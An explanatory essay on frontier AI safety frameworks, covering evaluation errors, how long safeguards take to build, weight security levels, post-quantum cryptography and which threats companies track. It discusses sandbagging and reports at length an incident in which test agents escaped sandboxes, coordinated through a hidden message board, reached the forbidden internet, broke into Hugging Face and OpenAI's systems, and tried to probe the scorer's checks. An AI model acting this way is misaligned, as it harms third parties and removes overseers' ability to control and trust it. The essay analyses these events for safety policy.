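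METR saw a modest effect of this kind when it moved its tests to new software. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The wide error ranges overlapped, but a closer comparison of individual tasks suggested that the differences for GPT-4o and o3 were real. The difference for GPT-4o was equivalent to about two months of progress at the latest rate.

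Anthropic reduces this error by testing model versions without safety training, because refusals could hide a model's capabilities. OpenAI also planned to fine-tune models for particular kinds of misuse to test the worst case it knew of. Neither approach can rule out a method that nobody has found yet.

A model can also improve after the test, because developers update it or outsiders build better tools for it. AISI's first results for Claude Mythos Preview went out of date when AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had completed before.

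Developers can allow for these improvements by lowering the trigger. If improvements after training continued to add a factor of three each year, as Anthropic estimated, developers would need to allow for a factor of about 1.7 over the six months after a test. The average is a weak basis for a safety margin, though, because one unusually good technique could add much more. A developer can retest a model it controls, but once it has published the weights, other people can keep improving the model without telling anyone.

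The hardest error to estimate arises when a model suspects it is being tested. It might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only while it thinks it is being watched. A study summarised in METR's *Notes* examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

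Recognising a test is not evidence that a model will underperform on it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR looked directly for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, when it evaluated GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that sandbagging was unlikely, though the review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading, which increased METR's confidence in the results.

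This method depends on models writing down their reasoning honestly enough for a reviewer to spot a plan to fail on purpose. METR expected that extending its approach to more capable models would take considerable work. Evaluators can estimate how much a different scaffold usually changes a score, but they have no comparable estimate for sandbagging, because a model that successfully hid an ability would leave no record of how much it had hidden.

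### Studies that finish after stronger models appear

Some of the most informative tests are too slow to keep up with AI development. The biology trial with human novices took more than a year, and several stronger models came out before it ended. Even METR's ordinary tests can fall behind. METR warns that its published results are not a complete record of the most capable models, and in mid-2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

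A late result can still show how well quick tests predict behaviour in the real world. If a laboratory trial finds that models with high scores on written questions barely help novices, developers can give less weight to a high score from the next model. This assumes that the relationship stays much the same as models improve, which Naam gives reason to doubt. Between June and October 2026, time horizons on OpenAI's own research work grew much more slowly than benchmark trends implied, so the gap between the two widened. A developer still relying on a gap measured in June would have overestimated its models' practical ability by October.

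In that example, the error leads to unnecessary safeguards. A gap can also narrow, such as when a developer finds a way to make its models much better at using laboratory advice or handling messy software. The old comparison would then lead the developer to underestimate the danger. To use a slow study as a guide to its latest model, a developer has to forecast how the gap has changed since the study began.

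### How much frequent testing helps

The usual reply is that developers should automate their tests and run them constantly. This would considerably reduce one part of the problem. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 3.2 in six months but only 1.2 in one month. A developer that tested monthly could allow for much less growth between tests, and errors in its forecast of that growth would matter less.

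A developer can also test a model while it is still in training. OpenAI planned to do this in its first framework, and Anthropic said it would monitor models during their main training run if it had to wait for better security. If the tests are frequent enough, they may show a gradual rise in capability where comparing two finished models would show a leap, and the developer can then stop training partway. If OpenAI's testers had run Zero Energy on early versions of GPT-6 Astra, they might have seen it succeed occasionally before it succeeded every time.

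Cost is becoming less of an obstacle for tests that computers can score. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. Staff time is still a limit, because people have to repair failed runs and check for cheating.

More tests also make a false alarm more likely. Suppose each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly setting off the trigger, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then about 10 percent with two tests and 46 percent with monthly tests. The developer can require a second test to confirm the first, but this takes time and adds another chance of missing a real danger.

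Repeating a test reduces random error but doesn't correct a flaw that affects every run. If evaluators use a poor scaffold, they can run the test every day and still underestimate the model. They will also keep missing an ability that none of their tests covers. If the model is hiding an ability, it may hide it each time. Frequent tests before release also can't show what users will achieve with techniques developed later.

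Automation also helps less with making new tests than with running old ones. AISI spent five months building a range that the next models solved at once, and METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Once models complete every task in a test, running it more often doesn't show how much further they have advanced. Evaluators have to forecast progress even to decide how hard to make the next test, because a range that takes five months to build has to challenge the models that exist when it is finished.

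Past tests also cannot set an upper limit on the next jump, because they show only the largest jump that evaluators have measured so far, under the training methods developers used at the time. A developer can add a generous allowance to its warning margin, but choosing the size of that allowance requires a forecast about models that nobody has trained. Frequent tests make that forecast easier by shortening the period it covers, provided the developer can also respond quickly. In the earlier example with a 24-month lead time, testing every month instead of every three months would reduce forecaster C's margin only from about 220 times to about 150 times, because nearly all of the margin covers the time needed to build the safeguard.

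## Safeguards that take years to build

An if-then commitment assumes that a developer can have a safeguard ready when the trigger fires, or soon enough afterwards that pausing until then is practical. A company that already filters dangerous requests can probably extend its filters to a new threat within weeks or months. Other safeguards need special buildings, redesigned chips, government vetting of staff or scientific discoveries. A company that waits for a test result before starting on these may be years late.

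The table sorts the main safeguards by lead time and applies the earlier example of forecasters C and D. In that example, C would start building a safeguard now if it took more than about 15 months to build, and D would start now if it took more than about 32 months.

| Safeguard | Approximate lead time | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters and limits on access | Weeks to months | Wait | Wait |
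| Company-wide security against criminals | A year or more (up to 20 months at Anthropic) | Start now, if it takes 20 months | Wait |
| Protection of model weights against states | Three years or more, with government help | Start now | Start now |
| Alignment methods | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear |

C and D agree about protecting weights against states, but they agree to start before any trigger has fired.

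### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 standard in its first policy in September 2023. In October 2024, according to Anthropic, its teams were still building the safeguards against misuse. The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025, 20 months after introducing the standard and seven months after publishing its plans.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. He believes it made the company's models harder to jailbreak, partly because it led researchers to prioritize better classifiers.

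Besides inventing the classifiers, staff had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap. They had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure that partners offering Anthropic's models ran the same filters. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous, and Karnofsky thinks the policy helped by giving them a common goal. Since much of this work was organisational, a company should need less time to add a second filter than it needed for the first. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to attack widely used cryptography, after finding new weaknesses in it in "recent months".

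The security half of ASL-3 affected the whole company. Anthropic planned to require several people to approve access to model weights, allow only trusted software on employees' computers, plant fake weights to catch intruders, and sweep its offices for listening devices. Many of these measures were already in place by October 2024. Karnofsky reports that much of the later effort went into limiting how much data could leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to copy a very large file of weights unnoticed. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on weights led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security improvements.

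The lead time also depended on what ASL-3 security meant. Some employees thought it should stop even a technically skilled colleague with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude attacks by all sophisticated insiders from the standard, rather than only those by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It activated the safeguards later that month, so the 20 months are the time it took to meet the narrower standard, and the broader one could have taken longer.

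### RAND's five security levels

The research organisation RAND (2024) defined five security levels (SLs) for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing about 30 experts. Each level describes the attackers a system at that level could probably stop. RAND's level numbers do not correspond exactly to those of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures |
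|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Guarded data centres, weights stored only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
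| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights kept on a completely isolated network (with exceptions for products in use), eight independent layers |

In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. RAND had left out measures that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so the obstacles were mainly engineering, cost and access to government expertise. Some measures could take years because companies would have to change how they built data centres. A company that needed to move up several levels quickly might have to start the slowest parts of the higher levels before finishing the lower ones.

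The experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer can therefore estimate how long the listed measures will take to install, but can't predict whether they will be enough.

AI companies may still have much security work to do. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

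In the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) cover only the measures that companies must plan years in advance. They belong to a task force, founded in March 2025, that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force plans for an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge well ahead of published research.

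Under the draft standard, a company would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections, in windowless rooms shielded against radio leaks. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times. The company would also need chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Current commercial chips don't fully do this. Manufacturers take years to add such features, so AI companies have to ask for them during chip design. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their employees well enough without government involvement.

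### Why preparation for ASL-4 stalled

Anthropic never fully defined its safeguards above ASL-3, but Karnofsky says people generally understood them to include protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps stopping such attackers from jailbreaking its models. Anthropic would have needed these safeguards once a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, or could dramatically accelerate AI research. In February 2026, its leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would cross these thresholds within two years.

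Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the safeguards in that time. Anthropic could have paused development, potentially for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect would have been similar, for instance by deploying models only in very limited settings. He opposed both options because he expected other developers to continue.

The urgency of the ASL-3 work was also gone. Staff could attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security step by step and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky concluded that commitments motivate a company best when the target is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic had based its higher levels on what would keep the risk low, without knowing whether it could build the safeguards they required.

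Karnofsky led the policy's rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a stake in how people judge the decision. But his view that these safeguards would take years is consistent with RAND's assessment of SL5 from two years earlier. Anthropic also cited that assessment when it warned that the safeguards for its higher levels might be impossible without collective action.

The requirements looked unachievable to Anthropic because its leaders thought the dangerous capabilities could arrive by 2028. If they had expected the capabilities in 2036, the company would have had ten years to build the safeguards and negotiate with governments. Anthropic then rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause. The original rule contained no date, but a forecast helped determine whether the company kept it.

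Karnofsky's lesson also has a drawback. A company that promises only what it expects to finish in time gives its staff a realistic goal, but it no longer promises that the safeguard will be strong enough for the danger.

### Alignment methods

Nobody can say how long it would take to align a highly capable AI system. Karnofsky is very uncertain about how large the risk is and how to reduce it. Some of the main problems may appear only in very advanced systems, which would make them hard to study in advance. He thinks researchers might come to understand the risks very well, perhaps because AI speeds up their work, or they might have only an educated guess about how dangerous a model is.

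Even under optimistic assumptions, research may have to start very early to be finished in time. Suppose researchers have a 20 percent chance of solving a problem in any given year. A developer that allowed three years for the research would be late about half the time, and would have to allow just over ten years for a 90 percent chance of success. This example is optimistic because researchers don't know whether alignment is solvable or what their annual chance of solving it is.

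Some security measures have the same problem. SL5 would require companies to screen all outside data for hidden attacks, such as training examples designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an open research problem and say the best current methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They propose that companies isolate incoming data and fund more research. An if-then commitment can require a working detector, but nobody knows when one will exist.

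### Replacing the internet's cryptography

AI companies cannot build every safeguard themselves. If a model can break the encryption that protects the internet, its developer can restrict the model, but the weakness remains and someone else may find it. The lasting safeguard is for governments and businesses to replace the encryption.

They had begun to do this because of quantum computers. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems, which experts believe would be hard for both. A 2022 US memorandum set a 2035 target for moving government systems to it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move their most important systems sooner. They must replace the methods computers use to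 agree on secret keys by the end of 2030, and digital signatures, which show that a message or program is genuine, by the end of 2031. A White House fact sheet quoted by Cybersecurity Dive attributed the faster schedule to progress in the quantum industry.

AI then provided a second reason to hurry. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, and on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) advised the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. The two companies announced the findings three days later, saying the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards.

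| Who | Earlier target | New target | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 2035 | End of 2030 for secret keys, end of 2031 for signatures | Progress in quantum computing |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years away | First half of 2027 | Weaknesses found with AI |

The tests worked as a trigger should, since the companies found the problem before any known attack and defenders had time to respond. The companies also shortened their own schedules from several years to about seven months at most. This suggests that lead time depends partly on how much priority a project gets, so an estimate made when nobody is in a hurry may be far too long.

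But Anthropic and OpenAI could move this fast only because post-quantum standards already existed. Many organisations will also find the change harder than a software company with plenty of engineers would. The NSA's advisory lists six steps, beginning with an inventory of the cryptography in use (R Street Institute, 2026, *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?*). An organisation has to know where it uses encryption before it can replace it. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. From 1 January, new purchases for national security systems must use post-quantum methods (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

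For some information, even a fast response comes too late. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they have the means. Suppose that in 2030 an agency uses the old encryption to send a message that must stay secret for ten years. Switching to new encryption in 2031 won't protect a copy that someone has already recorded, so the agency's schedule is safe for that message only if nobody can break the old encryption before 2040. A deadline for replacing cryptography therefore contains a forecast of what attackers will be able to do years after the replacement is finished.

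### How a condition becomes a decision for today

If a safeguard takes longer to build than the warning time a test can give, the developer has to decide whether to start building it before a model reaches the trigger.

Suppose a safeguard takes four years to build. A developer that starts at the end of 2026 will finish at the end of 2030. Waiting another year would leave the public unprotected during 2031, which matters if the dangerous capability has arrived by then. To decide whether to wait, the developer therefore has to estimate the chance that the capability will arrive before the end of 2031.

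That estimate is a timeline. Someone who expects the capability in 2029 will want to start building the safeguard now, while someone who expects it in 2045 can reasonably wait. Even if both have signed a rule that requires the safeguard at the danger level, the rule doesn't resolve their disagreement about this year's budget.

The rule can still help them by settling which safeguard they need and when it must be working, so they only have to argue about when to start. They can revisit that question each year with new test results, but each year of waiting delays completion by a year.

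### Starting early in stages

A developer can split a long project into slow preparations that it starts now and faster steps that it takes when the trigger is met. The SL5 task force wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The companies would first need suitable buildings, chips and security staff.

Once those preparations were complete, C and D could again agree on a conditional rule. With a lead time of six months and the same four months for testing, C would set the trigger at about 146 hours and D at about 370. Both are well above the 27 hours that public models have reached. The preparations would still have to begin years earlier, without a trigger.

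The earlier example with A and B shows how much early spending a sceptic might accept. The safeguard costs 10, prevents 100 units of harm, and follows a test that costs 1. Suppose the developer must spend part of the 10 before the test, or the safeguard won't be ready in time. B, who thinks the danger has a 5 percent chance of arriving, would agree to spend up to about 3.7 early. Someone who put the chance at 2 percent would agree to only about 0.8. A would accept the staged plan if the early part cost up to 7.5, and above that would rather build the whole safeguard immediately.

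Staging therefore helps most when the slow parts are cheap. Designing a secure building or asking a manufacturer for new chip features costs much less than moving all of a company's research into that building. If the slow parts are expensive, agreement again depends on when people expect advanced AI capabilities to arrive.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that mature risk management for AI could easily take decades, so companies should adopt rough practices quickly and keep improving them, as they do with their products. This approach works well for classifiers, which a company can update when someone finds a new jailbreak, but less well for buildings and chips, which are hard to change once finished.

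Early work may also go into the wrong design. Shortly before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic published separate research that slightly weakened the mathematical case for two of the new post-quantum standards. Otto reports that the company found no practical way to break them but was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. One remedy is to make cryptography easy to replace, so that an organisation can switch methods again without rebuilding everything. The equivalent for AI would be to spend first on parts that many possible safeguards need, such as an inventory of who and what can access the weights.

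Someone has to fund these safeguards before there is an emergency. The think tank IFP has published a proposal by researchers from the RAND project for a national effort to reach SL5. Anthropic has launched what it calls moonshot projects to look for unconventional ways to make information security much stronger. Both start before tests show that the safeguards are needed, so their supporters have to persuade others that the danger is likely enough to justify the cost.

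### Pausing until the safeguard is ready

A promise to pause can also give a developer time to finish its safeguards. If the developer keeps the promise, underestimating how long the safeguards take need not expose the public to the dangerous model. But if the danger is theft of the weights, the pause has to begin before the model becomes dangerous, so the developer needs frequent tests and an estimate of how much more capable further training will make the model.

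The longer the pause, the more the developer's decision depends on competitors. Suppose a safeguard takes 36 months to build and the trigger gives 12 months' warning, so the developer has to pause for 24. A competitor that continued could increase its models' time horizons about 100-fold during the pause at C's growth rate, or about 11-fold at D's. C would therefore expect the same promise to put the developer much further behind than D would. If the competitor's models were equally dangerous and less well protected, the pause might do little to protect the public.

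This reply is weakest for alignment. A developer may need to study more capable models to learn how to control them, which it can't do if it has stopped building them. It could continue research on existing models, but it would have to predict that this research would be enough. If that prediction was wrong, the developer would have to choose between pausing indefinitely and relaxing the rule.

### Choosing safeguards that help against many threats

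The case for starting early is stronger if a safeguard is useful regardless of which danger arises, as protection against theft often is. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against states substantially overlap with those needed against an AI system that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. AI companies also have a commercial reason to protect weights that are expensive to produce.

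These other benefits can make the timeline matter much less. In the earlier example, B would lose 5 on average by building the safeguard immediately. If the safeguard also brought benefits worth 5 by protecting against ordinary theft and other risks, B would break even without a test or a trigger. If those benefits were worth 10, they would cover the full cost even for someone certain that the danger would never arrive.

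Basic security comes closest to this. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of modern security infrastructure, which helps against almost every attacker. They disagreed most about the measures at SL4 and SL5 that would greatly reduce productivity. Few companies would adopt such measures, such as working in isolated, windowless rooms, just to stop ordinary criminals, so the main justification for them is the chance of an attack by a highly capable state. RAND also found that more research was needed before companies could serve customers with models protected at SL5.

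Supporters of broadly useful safeguards also have to predict what will be useful. Karnofsky once emphasised protecting model weights, but now doubts that this is the best priority, partly because they are so hard to protect from the strongest attackers. He thinks more modest security improvements might help against more threats.

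## Choosing which threats the commitments cover

A developer can prepare for a danger only if it has some idea what the danger is. Every frontier safety framework therefore lists the threats it covers, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Since no company can prepare for everything, the list amounts to a forecast of which harms will be most severe and which will come first.

### How OpenAI and Karnofsky chose their threats

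OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for choosing which threats to cover. If a risk meets all five, OpenAI calls it a Tracked Category, sets High and Critical thresholds for it, runs tests and prepares safeguards.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does it need a prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify how frontier AI would lead to severe harm | Yes, of how people or AI systems would use the capability |
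| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Partly, because results have to predict what would happen outside the test |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, of the scale of the harm |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Little, because the comparison is with the past |
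| Instantaneous or irremediable | People would feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could prevent it | Yes, of how well society could respond |

Requiring risks to be measurable can exclude a serious threat because secrecy makes it hard for a company to test. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its new Research Categories, which it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. One reason it gave was that building a nuclear weapon takes scarce materials and specialised equipment, which suggests that AI advice would add less to the risk. The other was that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

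One of Karnofsky's criteria concerns when a capability will arrive, but none of OpenAI's does. For his 2024 list of tripwires, Karnofsky looked for capabilities that "might emerge relatively soon", though he called predicting what future models will do, and when, "a fraught exercise". To keep the list short, he mostly considered abilities that some human experts already have. He also assumed that AI would work through a computer, as a remote employee does, so he included finding software flaws but not spying in person. Someone who expects capable robots within a few years would have reason to add threats that he left out.

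When people expect AI capabilities to arrive affects which if-then commitments they write, even if no commitment contains a date. Their forecasts can be rough, because they only have to decide whether a capability might arrive while the commitments are in use. People can also add a threat later, provided they notice it early enough to build a safeguard against it.

### How the lists differ and how they have changed

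The table compares Karnofsky's list with three that companies have published.

| Threat | Karnofsky, December 2024 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Research only | Removed | Yes |
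| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Removed | Yes |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Yes | Removed | No | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed separately |
| Models acting against their developer | Not listed separately | Research only | Added | Yes |

Persuasion shows how far forecasts can differ. OpenAI tracked it in 2023 but dropped it in April 2025, saying that it didn't fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI would rely instead on product rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning, and on investigating influence operations. Four months earlier, Karnofsky had included persuasion and suggested measuring it by, for example, the number of people who change their vote per dollar spent. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework.

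Anthropic changed its list on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. Williams and Freund report that it removed nuclear and radiological risks and all references to cyber operations. It divided chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones, and added "high-stakes sabotage", the risk that a model with extensive access to sensitive assets could manipulate the training or deployment of its successors. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think the removed risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic did not explain the removals, so outsiders can't check the forecast behind them.

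Laws and official codes have since brought some of these threats back into companies' frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice names harmful manipulation and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI set risk tiers for both in its Frontier Governance Framework, a year after it stopped tracking them in its own policy. California's SB 53 counts certain cyberattacks among its catastrophic risks, so Anthropic has to consider them in its separate compliance framework. Public officials have therefore done part of the forecasting for these two frameworks.

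### What happened with cyber capability

Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations while the capability was advancing quickly. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that its models' scores on hacking challenges had risen from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. It had begun to plan as though every new model could reach the High level. One of its models did so in February 2026, the same month Anthropic made its change. In September, cybersecurity became the first of OpenAI's categories to reach the Critical level, with the Astra model.

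These events don't prove that Anthropic's forecast was wrong. Its policy had only ever listed cyber operations as a capability under "active assessment", not as a formal category. A Critical rating also concerns what a model could do, and the actual damage may stay low if defenders use similar models. Anthropic had raised this possibility when it first declined to set a threshold. The company can still protect against cyber misuse outside the policy, as it did in December when it strengthened safeguards against attacks on cryptography. But version 3.0 did not specify a level of cyber capability at which outsiders could expect the company to act.

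### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. An agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than the models its customers use have, to measure what the tested models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

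The first warning signs came two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a store of software packages that many sandboxes shared. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

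On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced it to the test and the message board, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run. Artifactory failed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response hadn't understood how significant the agents' communication was.

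By the next day, agents had built a new message board and regained access to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the board by 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They used login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, together with unknown flaws in the platform's software, to run their own code on 41 of its servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

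The agents then attacked OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this behaviour. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the test's published paper and expected the automated scorer to check how they obtained each flag.

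Hugging Face described the intrusion as an attempt to get the test's answers, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check the agents were trying to evade, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the hacking "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning.

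California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

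The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

### Whether an existing trigger covered the break-in

OpenAI had warned of this kind of danger in general terms in its 2025 framework. It said that a model with strong cyber capability and the ability to act alone for long periods might bypass sandboxes and monitoring, which could undermine the company's efforts to manage every other risk. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company had also already rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity, which met one trigger.

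The High level required three kinds of protection, but none of them stopped the attack. OpenAI needed security controls during development, and it had tested its sandbox, but the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. It had to protect models against misuse before releasing them, but nobody was misusing a model here. It also had to protect against misaligned models in "large-scale internal deployment". The test was large, with tens of thousands of agents, but OpenAI could argue that a test isn't a deployment.

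Safety experts had already claimed in February that OpenAI failed to apply that last requirement to GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown. The agents in July reportedly worked on their own for days, so the requirement seems to have applied to them even on OpenAI's narrower reading.

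A Critical rating would have required safeguards even during development, but companies run tests like ExploitGym to find out whether a model should get that rating. If the test itself is dangerous, a trigger that depends on the result comes too late. OpenAI would have had to predict before the test that the models might escape. Its framework allowed for such a prediction, since it covers a model during development if the company's "forecasts and threat models" suggest a severe risk.

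The damage was also far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. A framework for severe harm can therefore leave out a relatively minor incident that is good evidence of worse to come.

OpenAI's main error was misjudging where the danger would appear. It said in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on training runs and internal use of its most advanced models because it considered these the riskiest. It didn't monitor the written reasoning of the agents taking this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since the company improved its monitoring after studying the incident. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol,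 and plans a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the Preparedness Framework.

### Harms that build up slowly

Karnofsky concedes in his Carnegie Endowment paper that slow, cumulative harms fit if-then commitments poorly. OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable excludes many of them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) class effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks, a category separate from malicious use and malfunctions.

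Harm may build up over a series of models without any single model crossing the threshold. Suppose a company promises to act if a new model causes at least 10 units more harm a year than the previous one, and each of 20 successive models adds 5 units. The company never has to act, although annual harm has risen by 100 units. It can fix this by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does with the tools available in 2021. The second model would then trigger the rule.

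A fixed baseline doesn't help if harm grows because more people use the same capability. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. If a model does each user a little harm, a hundredfold increase in users makes the total harm a hundred times larger without changing the model's test results.

The "then" part is also hard to write. If several companies' models together reduce the number of entry-level jobs, one company's pause may just send its customers to a competitor. The most useful response might be a change in tax or education policy, which a developer can't enact. Some slow harms might become irreversible and so meet OpenAI's criterion, but someone would have to predict when that would happen.

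The choice of threats limits the compromise advocates hope for. A person who worries mainly about jobs or human autonomy gains little from a rule about biological weapons, even if they agree with everyone else about timelines.

### Whether the same safeguards can cover a wrong list

Karnofsky wrote that further analysis might undermine any entry on his list or reveal better ones. His main reply is that many threats need the same safeguards, and Anthropic's ASL-3 security is consistent with this. Anthropic adopted it because of biological risk, but it also makes a model that is good at hacking harder to steal.

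This reply assumes that a listed threat will trigger the safeguard before an unlisted one causes harm. Suppose there are five serious threats, each equally likely to arrive first, and a company lists three of them. Even if one safeguard would work against all five, there is a 40 percent chance that an unlisted threat arrives first, when no safeguard is in place. The company can avoid this risk only by building the safeguard without waiting for a trigger.

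Different threats can also need different safeguards. Filters that block questions about biological viruses don't stop a user from asking for help with hacking. In the Hugging Face break-in, the danger came from agents already inside OpenAI's systems, so better isolation and monitoring would have addressed it more directly than misuse filters or protection against outside thieves.

A company can also adopt a catch-all clause, which commits it to respond to serious risks that aren't on its list. OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, included a process for identifying unknown risks. In the 2025 version, the company says it will review its Tracked Categories periodically, or when it learns something significant. A company can write such a clause without predicting a particular threat, but the clause can't name a test or a safeguard in advance. It works only if someone recognises the danger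 and is willing to interrupt the work. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let the test continue even though they had found the message board.

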